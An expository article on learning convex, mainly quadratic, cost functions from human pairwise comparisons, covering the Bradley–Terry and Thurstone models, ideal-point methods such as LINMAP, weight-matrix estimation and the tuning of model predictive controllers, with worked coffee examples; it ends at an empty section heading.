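# Learning convex cost functions from human pairwise comparisons

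## From choices between two options to a cost function

Methods for learning preferences from pairwise comparisons turn simple choices into a numerical measure of what a person wants. The person compares two options, such as two cups of coffee, two robot motions or two chatbot answers, and says which is better. The method uses many such choices to fit a function that assigns a number to every option, including options nobody has judged. A computer then searches for the option with the best number. Food scientists and market researchers used paired comparisons decades before engineers used them to tune controllers and AI developers used them to train language models. Researchers still disagree about how much of the function's shape to fix before collecting any comparisons.

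An *option* is anything a person can judge, described by a list of numbers called its features. A coffee's features might be teaspoons of sugar and centilitres of milk. A *comparison* is one answer to the question "which of these two options is better?"

### Why people compare and machines minimise

A pairwise comparison requires less of a judge than a score from one to ten, because the judge considers only two items and doesn't have to produce a number. The statistician Ralph Bradley described the problems with scores in a survey of taste testing, *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). Judges use the same scale differently. Some spread their scores over the whole range, others keep to one segment of it, and their averages differ. A single judge's use of the scale can also change. Bradley quotes two food researchers who called a numerical scale a "rubber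 yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples shrank once a third, better sample joined them.

The method has two drawbacks. Ten items already make 45 pairs to compare, and a choice does not show how large the difference was. Bradley accepted the second point but thought it weak where differences are small, since a score may then suggest more precision than the judge has. For language model training, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example to copy.

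In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) fit a function that scores each option separately, and they predict that the option with the lower score wins. The option with the lowest score is then the predicted winner against every other, so a controller can choose among thousands of options by minimising the function. They describe training a classifier that takes in both options and predicts the winner as the straightforward approach, but they reject it because its output concerns pairs and gives a controller nothing to minimise. No function that scores options separately can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

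### Cost, reward and the quadratic form

A *cost function* $f$ gives lower numbers to better options. Its negative, $r = -f$, is a *reward function*, which gives them higher numbers. For example, if $f$ assigns costs of 4 and 1 to two coffees, their rewards are −4 and −1, and the second coffee is better under both functions. Control engineers usually use costs, while language-model researchers usually use rewards.

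A function is *convex* if its value at any mixture of two options is at most the same mixture of their values:

$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)z) \le \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(z), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

For example, $f(x)=x^2$ passes the test at 0 and 4 because its value at the midpoint, 4, is less than the average of its values at the endpoints, 8.

A *quadratic cost* is the weighted squared distance between an option $x$ and the best conceivable option $a$, the *ideal point*:

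$$f(x) = (x-a)^\top M (x-a).$$

Suppose that a person's ideal coffee has one teaspoon of sugar and three centilitres of milk, and that an error of one teaspoon of sugar adds 4 to the cost while an error of one centilitre of milk adds 1. A coffee with two teaspoons of sugar and three centilitres of milk then has a cost of 4, and one with one teaspoon and four centilitres has a cost of 1.

The *weight matrix* $M$ holds these weights. Its diagonal entries say how much each feature matters alone, and its other entries say how pairs of features interact. With

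$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

one unit too much of both sugar and milk costs 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, whereas one unit too much sugar and one too little milk costs 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. This drinker minds the two excesses more when they come together.

$M$ must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, so that no step away from the ideal point lowers the cost. A quadratic cost is convex exactly when this condition holds. The 2×2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere fails because $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^\top M v = 1 + 1 - 4 = -2$. If the inequality is strict for every nonzero $v$, the matrix is *positive definite* and the best option is unique.

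### From answers to a fit

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the fit needs a rule that links costs to probabilities. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a positive worth $\pi$ and sets the probability of choosing A over B to $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Writing the worth as $\pi = e^{-f}$ turns this into a logistic function of the difference in cost:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(f(A)-f(B)\big)}.$$

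When two options have equal cost, the person picks each with probability 1/2. Between the coffees with costs 4 and 1, the person picks the lower-cost one with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.95. Adding ten to every cost would not change these probabilities, so comparisons leave some properties of a cost function undetermined.

Under the model, odds multiply along a chain. If someone prefers A to B at odds of three to one, and B to C at two to one, they must prefer A to C at six to one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this testable property to the statistician I. J. Good. Real tasters can come close to it. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley fitted the model to 372 comparisons among four variations of a product. The fitted model predicted that the second variation would beat the first in about 116 of 140 tastings, and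 it did so in 112. A test of the whole table found no more misfit than chance would produce. The tasters never compared the third variation with the fourth, but the fitted worths imply that the third would win 62% of the time. Bradley adds that in long experience with food and consumer tests the model usually fitted well, and that where it failed, some product often had a characteristic the others lacked. In such cases, one number may not be enough to describe each product.

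The loss that most researchers minimise follows from the model in a few steps. Let $y=1$ if the person chose A and $y=0$ if the person chose B, and let $p$ be the model's probability for A. The probability of the answer that the person actually gave is $p^y(1-p)^{1-y}$. For independent answers these probabilities multiply, and the best-fitting cost is the one that makes the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each answer then contributes the *cross-entropy loss*

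$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p) = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(f(\text{chosen})-f(\text{rejected})\big)\Big).$$

If the drinker chooses the coffee with a cost of 1 over the one with a cost of 4, the loss is about 0.05. For the opposite choice, the loss is about 3.05, and the fitting procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

When a cost predicts every answer correctly, multiplying it by ten lowers the loss further, so no finite cost is best. Krupa and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters. For ratings without such a penalty, Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that keeps the estimates finite: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other.

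An alternative, the *hinge loss*, skips probabilities and demands a margin:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + f(\text{chosen}) - f(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The hinge loss is zero once the chosen option's cost is lower by at least 1, and beyond that point the answer no longer influences the fit. In the coffee example, the loss is 0 for the expected choice and 4 for the surprising one. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) fits a quadratic cost from pairwise answers in a closely related way. Its optimization program resembles a ranking support vector machine, a classifier that separates winners from losers by a wide margin, and gives each comparison a slack variable, an allowance for the occasional inconsistent answer. The hinge loss suits a user who needs only the ordering, but unlike the cross-entropy loss, it does not by itself estimate how often a person would choose one option over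 another.

### Two meanings of "convex"

Papers in this field use the word for two different properties, and a method can have either without the other.

A cost function can be convex *in the options*. If the set of permitted options is also convex, then any option that no small change improves is the best overall. This makes the best option easy to find once the cost function has been learned.

A fitting problem can be convex *in the parameters*, which means that any local optimum is a best fit to the answers. This makes the learning easy but does not affect the later search. Both losses above are convex in the parameters whenever the cost is linear in them. Liu and colleagues show that, with a linear reward on fixed features, the Bradley–Terry fit reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, a routine statistical problem.

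| Function | Easy to find the best option? | Easy to find the best fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost, fitted through $M$ and $b=Ma$ | Yes | Yes |
| Linear reward on fixed features of a text | Not in general | Yes |
| Input-convex network | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted neural network | No | No |

An *input-convex network* is a neural network whose weights are constrained so that its output is a convex function of the option. The quadratic cost has a double "yes" because it expands to $x^\top Mx-2b^\top x$ plus a constant, which is linear in the unknowns $M$ and $b$. Krupa and colleagues instead write each weight matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose and fit the triangular matrix, which guarantees positive definiteness but makes the fit non-convex. They therefore ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the result with the highest accuracy on the test comparisons, which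 biases their reported accuracies slightly upward.

### What a controller does with the cost

*Model predictive control*, or MPC, steers a machine by planning repeatedly over a short horizon. At each time step, the controller measures the machine's state and uses a model of its dynamics to predict where different sequences of actions would lead. It finds the permitted sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first action, then repeats the process. The classical cost adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort, each with its own weight matrix. The controller has to minimise the cost at every step, often under time pressure, so it helps if the cost is convex in the options. The options that a person judges are trajectories, the records of states and actions over time. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa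 and colleagues, 2026) requires both trajectories in a pair to begin from the same state. Otherwise, a trajectory that starts at rest on the target would beat any that has to travel there, and the comparison would give no information about how to travel well.

### Three meanings of recovery

A claim that a method "recovers" a person's preferences can mean that it predicts their answers to new comparisons, that it finds the true parameters, such as the weight matrix, or that it selects an option they like. A method can do well in one of these senses and poorly in another, and Krupa and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation. They simulated three masses joined by springs, with forces on the outer two. In place of a human judge, they used a formula that always selected the trajectory with the lower quadratic cost under weight matrices hidden from the learning method. They fitted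 a quadratic cost to these choices, used a controller to minimise it, and evaluated the resulting motion with the hidden cost.

| Comparisons used | New answers predicted | Hidden cost above that of a controller with the true matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None (random matrices) | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 35.5% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.3% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the fit succeeded at both prediction and choice, but the learned matrices did not necessarily resemble the true ones. They typically had substantial off-diagonal entries, although the true matrices were diagonal. Using the learned matrices to infer which features the judge cared about would therefore have been misleading, even though the controller worked.

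In the middle rows, going from 60 comparisons to 100 raised prediction accuracy slightly but made the controller's motion worse. Random matrices already predicted more than four answers in five, probably in part because this study paired trajectories with different starting states, which made many comparisons easy under almost any cost function. An accuracy above 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the comparisons were. The experiment also favored the method, because the judge was perfectly consistent and had preferences of exactly the form the method assumed.

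### Where the ideas came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed using inconsistent answers as a source of measurement. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. The impression that each specimen makes must therefore fluctuate, and Thurstone defined the psychological scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen then determines its distance from the other. In the simplest version, where all impressions fluctuate equally, a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 units above the other, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single impression. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value* and considered the law's independence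 of physical measurement its main characteristic.

Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 for work on taste, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had devised it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. It differs from Thurstone's in the noise it assumes. According to Hamilton and colleagues, a sensation that averages many small stimuli leads to the normal distribution and Thurstone's model, while one that follows the strongest stimulus leads to Bradley and Terry's. They add that the two fits are usually very similar in practice. In an early example that Bradley recounts, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet's pork in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. The pooled answers showed no clear difference between the diets because the judges' tastes cancelled out. The same can happen with any method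 that fits one cost function to many people's answers.

Neither model, in its basic form, can rate an item that no one has compared, because each item's worth is a separate number. The psychologist Clyde Coombs removed this limit with a geometric model. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Coombs (2024) traces this ideal point model to his 1952 paper "A Theory of Psychological Scaling". Coombs placed people and options on the same line. Each person sits at an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer. That point may not match any existing option, just as a voter's ideal party may not be on the ballot. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, joined the two traditions by estimating consumers' ideal points, in several dimensions, from noisy paired comparisons of products. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply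 the same geometry to language models. In their model, the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two options' squared distances from the ideal point. If a logistic curve converts that difference into a probability, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a quadratic cost.

Current methods differ in whether they keep that geometry. Some fix a quadratic cost in advance and learn only its weight matrix and ideal point. Others train a *neural reward model*, a network that scores options with no constraint on the shape of the function, which makes the search harder. A third group requires the cost to be convex, for instance by using an input-convex network, and learns everything else from the comparisons.

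## The case for assuming a quadratic cost

A quadratic cost is attractive because a computer can reliably fit it to a person's answers and then find the best option. In *Motion Preference Learning*, the control engineers Kingston and Egerstedt wanted puppets and robots to move in ways that people find expressive, so they had to find the best motion as well as score the ones they had. Other researchers had used support vector machines to learn scores from comparisons, but Kingston and Egerstedt saw a problem with each version. The plain version produces a linear cost, which has no lowest point. Under a linear cost, if adding sugar improves a dish, adding more always improves it further. The version with a *kernel*, which lets the classifier draw curved boundaries, produces a cost that may have many dips, and a search can stop in the wrong one. A quadratic cost has a single lowest point, which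 a computer can find by convex optimisation.

A simple form also needs fewer answers. *Multi-Dimensional Preference Analysis*, Wierenga's review for market researchers, orders three models from least to most flexible. In the vector model, more of an attribute is always better or always worse. In the ideal point model, a person's liking can rise with the amount of an attribute up to some point and then fall. In the conjoint measurement model, each attribute has its own curve, which may take any shape. Each model contains the one before it as a special case, and Wierenga warns that the more flexible models need more data.

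The parameters are also easy to interpret. The ideal point is described in the same units as every other option, so a company can try to make it, and the weights are rates of exchange between features. A person can inspect these parameters for errors, which is much harder to do with the thousands of weights in a neural network.

A smooth cost has zero slope at its lowest point, so it usually grows like a quadratic for small steps away from that point, whatever its overall shape. This argument weakens as options get further from the ideal. It also does not apply to a buyer who rejects every car with fewer than five seats, because that buyer's cost has a jump. Wierenga describes several such rules, and doubts that anyone will ever be able to say which rule consumers follow for a given product. On this view, a preference model at best approximates a consumer's thinking, although it may still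 predict purchases well.

### How one answer narrows down the ideal point

The simplest case gives every feature the same weight and ignores interactions, so that the cost is the ordinary squared distance to the ideal point $a$. Suppose that a person chooses option $x$ over option $z$. Then $x$ is closer to the ideal point:

$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2 < \lVert z-a\rVert^2.$$

When one multiplies out both sides, the term $\lVert a\rVert^2$ appears on each and cancels. What remains is

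$$(z-x)^\top a < \tfrac12 (z-x)^\top (z+x).$$

Only $a$ is unknown in this inequality, and it appears linearly. The inequality therefore describes a *half-space*, the part of the space on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary crosses the line segment between the two options at its midpoint and at a right angle. The ideal point lies on the same side as the chosen option.

Each further answer restricts the ideal point to another half-space. For example, a coffee drinker's options could be pairs of numbers, with teaspoons of sugar first and centilitres of milk second.

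| Chosen | Rejected | Midpoint | What follows for the ideal coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | More than 1 teaspoon of sugar |
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | Less than 3 teaspoons of sugar |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | More than 1 centilitre of milk |
| (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 3) | Less than 3 centilitres of milk |

The ideal point lies in the square from 1 to 3 on both axes. Every coffee in that square contains both sugar and milk, although none of the coffees in the table do. The four answers support a conclusion about untasted combinations only because the form of the cost is fixed in advance, so the conclusion could be wrong if that form is inaccurate.

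Some answers are redundant. If the drinker prefers A to B and B to C, the inequality for A over C is the sum of the other two. In an earlier paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, Kingston and Egerstedt remove such answers before fitting a cost, which makes the optimisation faster.

### Choosing one point from the region

The answers usually leave a whole region of possible ideal points, but a controller or product designer needs a single point. Kingston and Egerstedt choose the *Chebyshev center*, the center of the largest ball that fits inside the region. It is the point that can be moved furthest in every direction without contradicting any answer.

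For answer $i$, let $d_i = z_i - x_i$ be the step from the chosen option to the rejected one, and let $b_i = \tfrac12 d_i^\top(z_i+x_i)$. The estimate solves

$$\min_{a,\,t}\; t \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d_i^\top a - b_i \le t\,\lVert d_i\rVert \quad\text{for every answer } i.$$

Dividing $d_i^\top a-b_i$ by the length of $d_i$ gives the signed distance from $a$ to the boundary of half-space $i$, which is negative when $a$ is on the permitted side. The number $t$ is at least as large as the largest of these distances, so minimizing $t$ puts $a$ as deep inside the region as possible. The radius of the ball is $-t$. Because the objective and constraints are linear, this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves exactly.

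For the coffee drinker, the constraints are

$$1-a_1\le t,\qquad a_1-3\le t,\qquad 1-a_2\le t,\qquad a_2-3\le t.$$

Adding the first two constraints gives $-2\le 2t$, so $t\ge -1$, with equality only if $a_1=2$. The other two constraints give $a_2=2$ in the same way. The estimate is therefore (2, 2), or two teaspoons of sugar and two centilitres of milk, which is not one of the coffees the drinker saw.

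The same program works for options with very many features, such as videos of a moving figure. Moving $a$ at right angles to all the steps $d_i$ changes none of the constraints, so the program can search only weighted combinations of the options that people compared. It then has one unknown per comparison, however many features each option has, and it needs only the inner products between options.

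A linear program needs all the answers in memory. For answers that keep arriving, Kingston and Egerstedt give a method that stores only the current estimate. If a new answer's half-space contains the estimate, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the estimate to the nearest point on the half-space's boundary. In the example above, the first answer would move the estimate from black coffee to (1, 0) and the third would move it to (1, 1), while the second and fourth would leave it unchanged. Each move brings the estimate closer to the true ideal point, which lies on the far side of the boundary. Kingston and Egerstedt prove that the estimate converges to the ideal point if every answer is correct and the options come at random from a distribution that covers the neighbourhood of that point. A wrong answer can move the estimate away from the ideal point, and the method can't detect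 the error by checking earlier answers because it doesn't store them.

### When the answers conflict or the region has no limit

Suppose the drinker also chose six teaspoons of sugar over two. That answer puts the ideal above four teaspoons, but an earlier one put it below three, so no point satisfies both. The linear program for the largest ball still has a solution, but $t$ is now positive, and the solution is a point that minimizes the largest violation. Here that point has 3.5 teaspoons of sugar, which is half a teaspoon on the wrong side of each boundary.

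In the example, one mistaken answer about sugar also makes the estimate for milk less precise. The answers about milk were consistent, but any amount from 0.5 to 3.5 centilitres now gives the same worst violation of 0.5, so the program could return any of these instead of 2. Methods that add up the errors over all the answers, including logistic regression, are less affected by a single mistake.

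A conflict can also mean that the assumed form is wrong. Someone who likes coffee either black or very sweet will choose both (0, 0) and (4, 0) over (2, 0). The first choice would put the ideal below one teaspoon and the second would put it above three, so no ideal point fits both answers, even though both are sincere.

Finding an ideal point that fits all the answers is weaker evidence for the assumption. Kingston and Egerstedt treat such a fit in their own experiment as a sign that the assumption was a good one. But if each option has at least as many features as there are options, some ideal point will generally fit any set of answers that contains no cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the options are videos, a perfect fit is therefore little evidence that people judge by distance from an ideal.

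The region can also extend without limit. If the drinker had chosen only (2, 0) and (0, 2) over black coffee, any coffee with more than one teaspoon of sugar and more than one centilitre of milk could be the ideal, and balls of any size would fit. Kingston and Egerstedt then look for the best direction $v$ in place of the best point:

$$\min_{v,\,p}\; p \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d_i^\top v\le p\,\lVert d_i\rVert \;\text{ for every } i,\qquad \lVert v\rVert\le 1.$$

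For these two answers, $v$ points equally towards more sugar and more milk. The cost becomes the linear function $-2v^\top x$. This is the vector model again, which Wierenga describes as an ideal point model whose ideal point lies at infinity. The program is still convex, and whenever the region has an interior, it is equivalent to training a support vector machine on the steps $d_i$ scaled to equal length. A designer can learn from the result what to add, but not how much. The experiment with animated motions ended with the same limitation.

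### Why the weights matter

Equal weights are a strong assumption, and they can lead to the wrong ideal point even when the answers are perfect. With a weight matrix $M$, the difference between the costs of two options is

$$f(x)-f(z) = x^\top M x - z^\top M z - 2(x-z)^\top M a.$$

The term $a^\top M a$ involves only the ideal point, so it appears in both costs and cancels. If $M$ is known, each answer still confines the ideal point to a half-space. The boundary passes through the midpoint of the two options, but it is generally no longer perpendicular to the line between them.

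Take the earlier drinker whose weight matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The four answers in the table now imply

$$4 < 4a_1+a_2 < 12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 < a_1+a_2 < 3.$$

This region is a parallelogram centred on (2, 0), a coffee with no milk. The previous estimate of (2, 2) lies outside it. A drinker with this matrix and an ideal of (2, 2) would assign a cost of 16 to (0, 2) but only 12 to (0, 4), because the extra milk partly makes up for the missing sugar. That drinker would have given the opposite answer to the last question. The same four answers give two different estimates of the ideal coffee, depending on the weights.

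When $M$ and $a$ are both unknown, the substitution $b=Ma$ keeps the expression linear in the unknowns. In the simplest version, the features have separate weights $w_k$ and don't interact, so that $b_k=w_ka_k$ and

$$f(x)-f(z)=\sum_k w_k\,(x_k^2-z_k^2)-2\sum_k b_k\,(x_k-z_k).$$

A linear program can fit $w_k$ and $b_k$, and the ideal amount of each feature is then $a_k=b_k/w_k$. If $w_k$ is zero but $b_k$ is not, the person always wants more of that feature or always wants less.

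Market researchers have solved this problem with linear programming for half a century. In *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, Srinivasan and Shocker (1973) proposed LINMAP, a procedure that estimates both the ideal point and the weights from one person's paired comparisons. It uses a linear program to minimise a measure of "poorness of fit" over all possible solutions. The user can require the weights to be non-negative or leave them free. A negative weight turns the ideal amount of a feature into the amount the person likes least, and the cost is then no longer convex.

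In simulations, LINMAP recovered the true ideal point and weights on average, and it still performed satisfactorily when about 20% of the comparisons were wrong. Individual fits can still be far off, because large errors can cancel in the average. The tolerance for wrong comparisons matters more in practice, because people make mistakes.

*A Consumer-Based Methodology for the Identification of New Product Ideas* applies LINMAP to each person in a representative sample of a product's users to map their ideal points and weights, then searches the space of attributes for the best new product. A simple, readable formula for each person's preferences makes it possible to score a product that doesn't exist yet against the whole sample.

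*Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* extends the approach by adding a second kind of question, in which the person compares one pair of options with another pair. The answers give information about how strongly the person prefers one option to another. The resulting linear program, LINPAC, reduces to LINMAP when the researcher uses only comparisons between two individual options.

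### Learning a full weight matrix

Separate weights for each attribute cannot express interactions between attributes. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper who wants one material in a \$50 shoe and a different one in a \$200 shoe. They estimate the ideal point together with a full weight matrix, and describe their method as the first they know of to estimate both at once. LINMAP had already estimated the ideal point and weights together, but without interactions, and Srinivasan and Shocker had discussed a generalisation that also rotates the attribute space.

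Xu and Davenport first give every option an unknown cost and collect these costs in a list $c$. For comparison $k$, let $\delta_k$ be the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the rejected one. The hinge loss $\max(0,\,1+\delta_k)$ pushes each $\delta_k$ down to −1 or lower, so that the costs agree with the answers.

The next step ties these costs to a quadratic form. Let $q_k(M)=x_k^\top Mx_k-z_k^\top Mz_k$, where $x_k$ is the chosen option and $z_k$ the rejected one, and let $R$ be the matrix whose rows are the differences $x_k-z_k$. The expansion above then reads, for all comparisons together,

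$$\delta = q(M)-2RMa.$$

The ideal point appears only in the last term, and that term is always $R$ times some vector. Let $R^{+}$ be the pseudo-inverse of $R$, a stand-in for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Multiplying a list of numbers by $I-RR^{+}$ removes the part that $R$ times a vector could produce. What survives must be zero:

$$(I-RR^{+})\big(q(M)-\delta\big)=0.$$

This condition holds exactly when some ideal point reproduces all the cost differences, but the ideal point itself has dropped out. The condition is linear in $M$ and $\delta$, so it can serve as a constraint in a convex program:

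$$\min_{M,\,c,\,\zeta}\;\sum_k \max(0,\,1+\delta_k)+\gamma_1\sum_k\zeta_k+\gamma_2\lVert M\rVert_F^2+\gamma_3\lVert c\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad -\zeta\le (I-RR^{+})\big(q(M)-\delta\big)\le\zeta,\qquad M\succeq 0.$$

The slack variables $\zeta_k$ allow small departures from the quadratic form, and $\gamma_1$ sets how heavily they are penalized. The terms with $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ keep the matrix entries and the costs from growing too large. The constraint $M\succeq0$ requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which makes this a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

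Given an estimate of $M$, least squares gives the ideal point as the value of $a$ that brings $2RMa$ closest to $q(M)-\delta$, with a small penalty on the size of $a$. Xu and Davenport also try alternating between the two steps. They put the estimated ideal point back into the equation, solve for the matrix again, and repeat until the estimate converges.

The method was tested on simulated people who never made a mistake. Each trial used 100 random options, a random ideal point and a random weight matrix, with two, five or ten features. As the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500, the errors in both the ideal point and the matrix fell rapidly towards zero, and the method identified nearly all of the ten best options. The complete ranking improved more slowly because many options were almost equally far from the ideal point, which made their exact order hard to determine. In a test with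 five features, the alternating version helped only between about 40 and 200 comparisons, where it cut the error in the ideal point by up to nearly 60%. With fewer comparisons there was too little information to refine the estimate, and with more the first estimate was already accurate.

Two choices made this test easier than real use. The simulated answers contained no noise, and Xu and Davenport discarded matrices that gave almost no weight to some combination of features. The ideal point is hard to locate with such matrices.

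They also compared their method with two methods that assume equal weights, on problems with two features. Their method found a better ideal point, a better ranking and more of the best options when the true weights were unequal. Learning the weights did very little harm even when they were equal. So a user who is unsure about the weights has little reason to fix them in advance, at least when there are few features.

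### A readable result from admissions decisions

Xu and Davenport used the method on applications for a PhD programme in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech. The records covered more than 3,000 applicants in three groups: admitted with a fellowship, admitted, and rejected. Nobody had compared applicants in pairs, so Xu and Davenport constructed the comparisons by assuming the department preferred anyone in a higher group to anyone in a lower one. A sample of 100 applicants gave 3,333 pairs. Five features described each applicant: the grade average, three scores from the GRE (a standardised admission test) and a score for letters of recommendation.

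The learned ideal applicant was odd.

| Feature | Learned ideal | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 158.08 | 170 |
| GRE quantitative | 162.50 | 170 |
| GRE writing | 4.68 | 6 |
| Grade average | 4.06 | 4.0 |
| Letters | 15.28 | about 20.09 |

Xu and Davenport had expected the ideal point to have the highest possible value of every feature. They attribute the result to what the features leave out. Large groups of rejected applicants had higher average GRE scores than some fellowship holders, presumably because the department valued things that the five features did not capture, so the fitted model showed a preference for moderate scores. A quadratic cost with a finite ideal point allows this result, whereas a vector model would have made each score count consistently for or against the applicant. The distortion is easy to see in the table, since a department is unlikely to prefer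 a verbal score of 158 to one of 170, but it would be harder to spot in a neural network.

The weight matrix looked more sensible. Xu and Davenport interpreted it by splitting it into *eigenvectors*, combinations of features that affect the cost independently of one another. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that gives its importance. The three most important combinations were a weighted difference between grades and the writing score, a weighted sum of the same two, and the letters. The verbal and quantitative scores mattered least, as Xu and Davenport had predicted. In a fit with only those two scores, an applicant needed a much higher verbal score to make up for a slightly lower quantitative one.

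However, the order of importance may partly reflect the units. A weight measures the effect of one unit, and one point is a quarter of the grade scale but only a fortieth of the range of the verbal and quantitative scores. If the researcher fitted the model with the features on their original scales, those two scores could have small weights even if the department cared about them a good deal. Readers of a weight matrix need to know how the researcher scaled the features.

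A second set of records contained 88 applicants with scores from 1 to 10. Using fewer than 20% of the possible comparisons, the method identified more than 80% of the top 11 applicants and more than 90% of the top 17 and of the top 22. The method learned from comparisons among the same 88 applicants it then ranked, so the test shows that a quadratic cost can fill in missing comparisons within a group, but not how well it would rank next year's applicants.

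### Trajectories and the controller's objective

For a machine that must reach a target, the engineer already knows the ideal point, which is to be at rest on the target and use no effort. Only the weights remain to be learned, which determine how to trade speed against effort, or an error in one part of the machine against an error in another. These weights are hard to set by hand because, as El Hasnaouy and colleagues explain, they often have no direct relation to the motion that results when the controller replans at every step.

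Krupa and colleagues learn the weights from comparisons of trajectories. They measure the machine's state $s_k$ and its control action $u_k$ as deviations from the target, and give a trajectory $T$ of $N$ steps the cost

$$\sigma(T)=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} s_k^\top Q\,s_k+u_k^\top R\,u_k.$$

The same two matrices apply at every step, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the length of the trajectory. The paper's example of three masses on springs, with six state variables and two forces, has 24 unknowns.

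Suppose a machine has one position and one force, and a judge compares two of its trajectories. Trajectory A reaches the target quickly, with squared positions that add up to 1.25 and squared forces that add up to 2. Trajectory B is gentler, with sums of 2 and 0.5. If $q$ is the weight on position and $r$ the weight on force, A costs $1.25q+2r$ and B costs $2q+0.5r$. If the judge chooses A, then $q>2r$. With the ideal point known, each answer confines the weights to a half-space, just as each answer confined the ideal point to a half-space when the weights were known.

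Krupa and colleagues don't look for a point inside this region. They put the cost difference into the Bradley–Terry model and minimise the cross-entropy loss, which allows for inconsistent answers. For the choice of A over B, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(1.5r-0.75q)\big).$$

The exponent is linear in $q$ and $r$, so the loss is convex in the weights. The same holds for full matrices, because the difference in cost between any two trajectories is linear in the entries of $Q$ and $R$. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, and one could therefore fit $Q$ and $R$ by convex optimisation, much as Xu and Davenport do.

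Krupa and colleagues instead fit the triangular matrix $L$ from the *Cholesky decomposition*, $Q=LL^\top$. They keep its diagonal entries at 0.01 or above, a constraint simple enough for general-purpose machine learning software to handle. They run 200 steps of Adam, an optimiser popular for training neural networks, and then up to 1,000 steps of L-BFGS-B, which enforces the lower bounds. Even with 1,000 comparisons, a fit on a laptop took less than three seconds on average.

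In the one-position example, this encoding replaces $q$ with $\ell^2$, and the loss is no longer convex. The values $\ell=1$ and $\ell=-1$ both give $q=1$ and so the same loss, but their midpoint, $\ell=0$, gives $q=0$ and a higher loss, which cannot happen with a convex function. The lower bound excludes $\ell=-1$, but the loss is still concave near zero. Using 20 random starting points is the usual precaution against stopping at a poor fit.

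Optimizing over the Cholesky factor $L$ instead of $Q$ makes the problem nonconvex, but here it adds no false local minima. Each positive definite matrix has exactly one Cholesky factor with a positive diagonal, so a local minimum over the factors is also a local minimum over the matrices. The problem over the matrices is convex, so every local minimum is global. The small penalty on the squared entries of $L$ keeps it convex, because the penalty equals a multiple of the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$. Different starting points can still give different results when the solver stops early where the loss is almost flat.

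After the fit, the controller uses the learned cost directly as its objective. Krupa and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods for tuning controllers by preference, which try one set of controller settings after another and fit a model of how the person judges the outcomes. Their method learns a cost for trajectories, so it can use comparisons of trajectories from any controller. If the machine's dynamics are linear and its limits are simple bounds on the forces, planning with the learned cost is a *quadratic program*, for which fast solvers are widely available. With nonlinear dynamics, the set of possible trajectories is generally not convex, so a convex cost alone no longer makes the best plan easy to find.

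A quadratic cost also lets engineers use an established theory of stability, which describes when a controller is sure to bring the machine to its target and keep it there. Krupa and colleagues warn that an arbitrary learned objective, such as an ordinary neural network, does not guarantee stability. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that the stability conditions for the classical quadratic objective are well known. Their cost adds a term $s_N^\top P s_N$ for the state at the end of the planning horizon, which can account for what happens after the horizon. They learn this third matrix, $P$, from comparisons as well. Learning $P$ from preferences does not by itself satisfy the stability conditions, which typically also require the plan to end inside a suitable set of states. An engineer still has to check the learned controller or add that constraint.

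## The case for an unrestricted neural reward model

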